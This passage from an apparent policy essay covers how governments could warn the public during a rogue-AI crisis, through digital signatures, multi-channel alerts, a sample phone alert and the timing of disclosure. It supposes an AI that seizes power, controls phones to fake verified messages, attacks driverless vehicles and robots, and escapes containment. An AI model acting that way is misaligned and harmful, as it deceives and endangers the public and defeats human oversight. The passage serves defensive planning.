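The government could use a digital signature to show that a message is real. It signs the message with a private key, and any phone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign new messages. A secret code would not work because it would not stay secret if millions of people knew it. A signature would stop the fake transmitters from fooling people as long as the private key remained secret, but it would not help if the AI controlled the phone, because the phone could then display "verified" beside any message.

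The best protection is probably to repeat the message through several channels that an AI can't easily control at once. DeYoung found that people in Hawaii wanted several cues before they believed the warning. A government could broadcast the same short text by phone and radio, post it on paper at fire stations and have local officials read it aloud in person, so that people could compare the versions. A national leader would still have to explain the major decisions, but a fire chief whom residents already know may be more convincing about what to do right away.

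The AI's developer should provide technical facts but would be a poor main spokesperson. Few people trust the industry's leaders, and the company could be sued over whatever it said. Before any crisis begins, officials should also tell people where real announcements will appear, much as Ukraine warned its citizens about fakes before the Zelensky video.

### What should people be told to do?

Murthy and colleagues recommend that alerts include clear instructions for the people in danger. The officials in RAND's European exercises likewise preferred specific advice to general warnings. American phone alerts can contain up to 360 characters, according to Fowlkes, so there is room for several instructions. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, for example, an alert could have read:

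> A cyberattack is affecting driverless vehicles and robots in Los Angeles County. The cause is unknown. Keep away from moving machines. Unplug your own if it is safe. Do not smash machines. Expect fake messages. Call 911 only if someone is in danger. The next update will be on local radio and posted at fire stations at 6 pm.

This message doesn't mention a rogue AI because nobody had identified one yet. It tells people when and where to look next, so they have less reason to search for rumours in the meantime. It also settles the argument over destroying machines by telling people to unplug them instead, though participants who wanted civil defence might disagree. The government would need separate instructions for schools, since parents would want to know whether to collect their children.

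If an AI had publicly claimed power, a later message should say so and explain that the claim has no legal effect. It should also say which public services are still working and who is running them. Telling people to ignore everything from the AI could be dangerous if the AI controlled a water plant and truthfully warned that the water was unsafe. It would be better to tell them to check such warnings with the local water company before drinking the water.

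### Tell people early, or wait for confirmation?

Officials have good reasons to be careful about announcing that an AI has seized power. The announcement could start a run on the banks, and it would be hard to take back if the message turned out to be a hoax. Fowlkes told Congress that Hawaii's "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts. DeYoung is less pessimistic, because disaster research generally finds that false alarms do not stop people from heeding later ones. But her respondents said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. A false announcement about a rogue AI might therefore damage trust in later announcements about rogue AIs more than trust in warnings about other dangers.

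Delaying a public warning would also do harm. People would miss the chance to fill water containers or contact relatives while the phones still worked. They would also see machines failing, and others would offer explanations if the government did not. The AI could publish its claim at any moment, and officials who had known about the attack for days would then have to explain their silence before anyone listened to their advice. The long delays in disclosing the breakouts of 2026 would also hurt their credibility.

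Officials can avoid much of this dilemma by describing the danger and the damage immediately, admitting that they don't know the cause, and mentioning a rogue AI only when they have evidence for it. They would know that vehicles were crashing long before they knew who was responsible, and people need to keep away from the vehicles whoever is responsible. If the AI's claim is already spreading, officials should acknowledge it and say that they are checking it.

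The case for secrecy is strongest when an announcement would help the AI. If engineers were about to isolate the only data centre where it was running, warning the public could also warn the AI. Officials could justify waiting an hour or two for the engineers to finish, but they should set the time limit in advance. Otherwise, they could keep the public uninformed indefinitely because they always expected the operation to succeed soon. A threatening message with no visible effect is also a poor reason for a national alert, since its sender may only want publicity.
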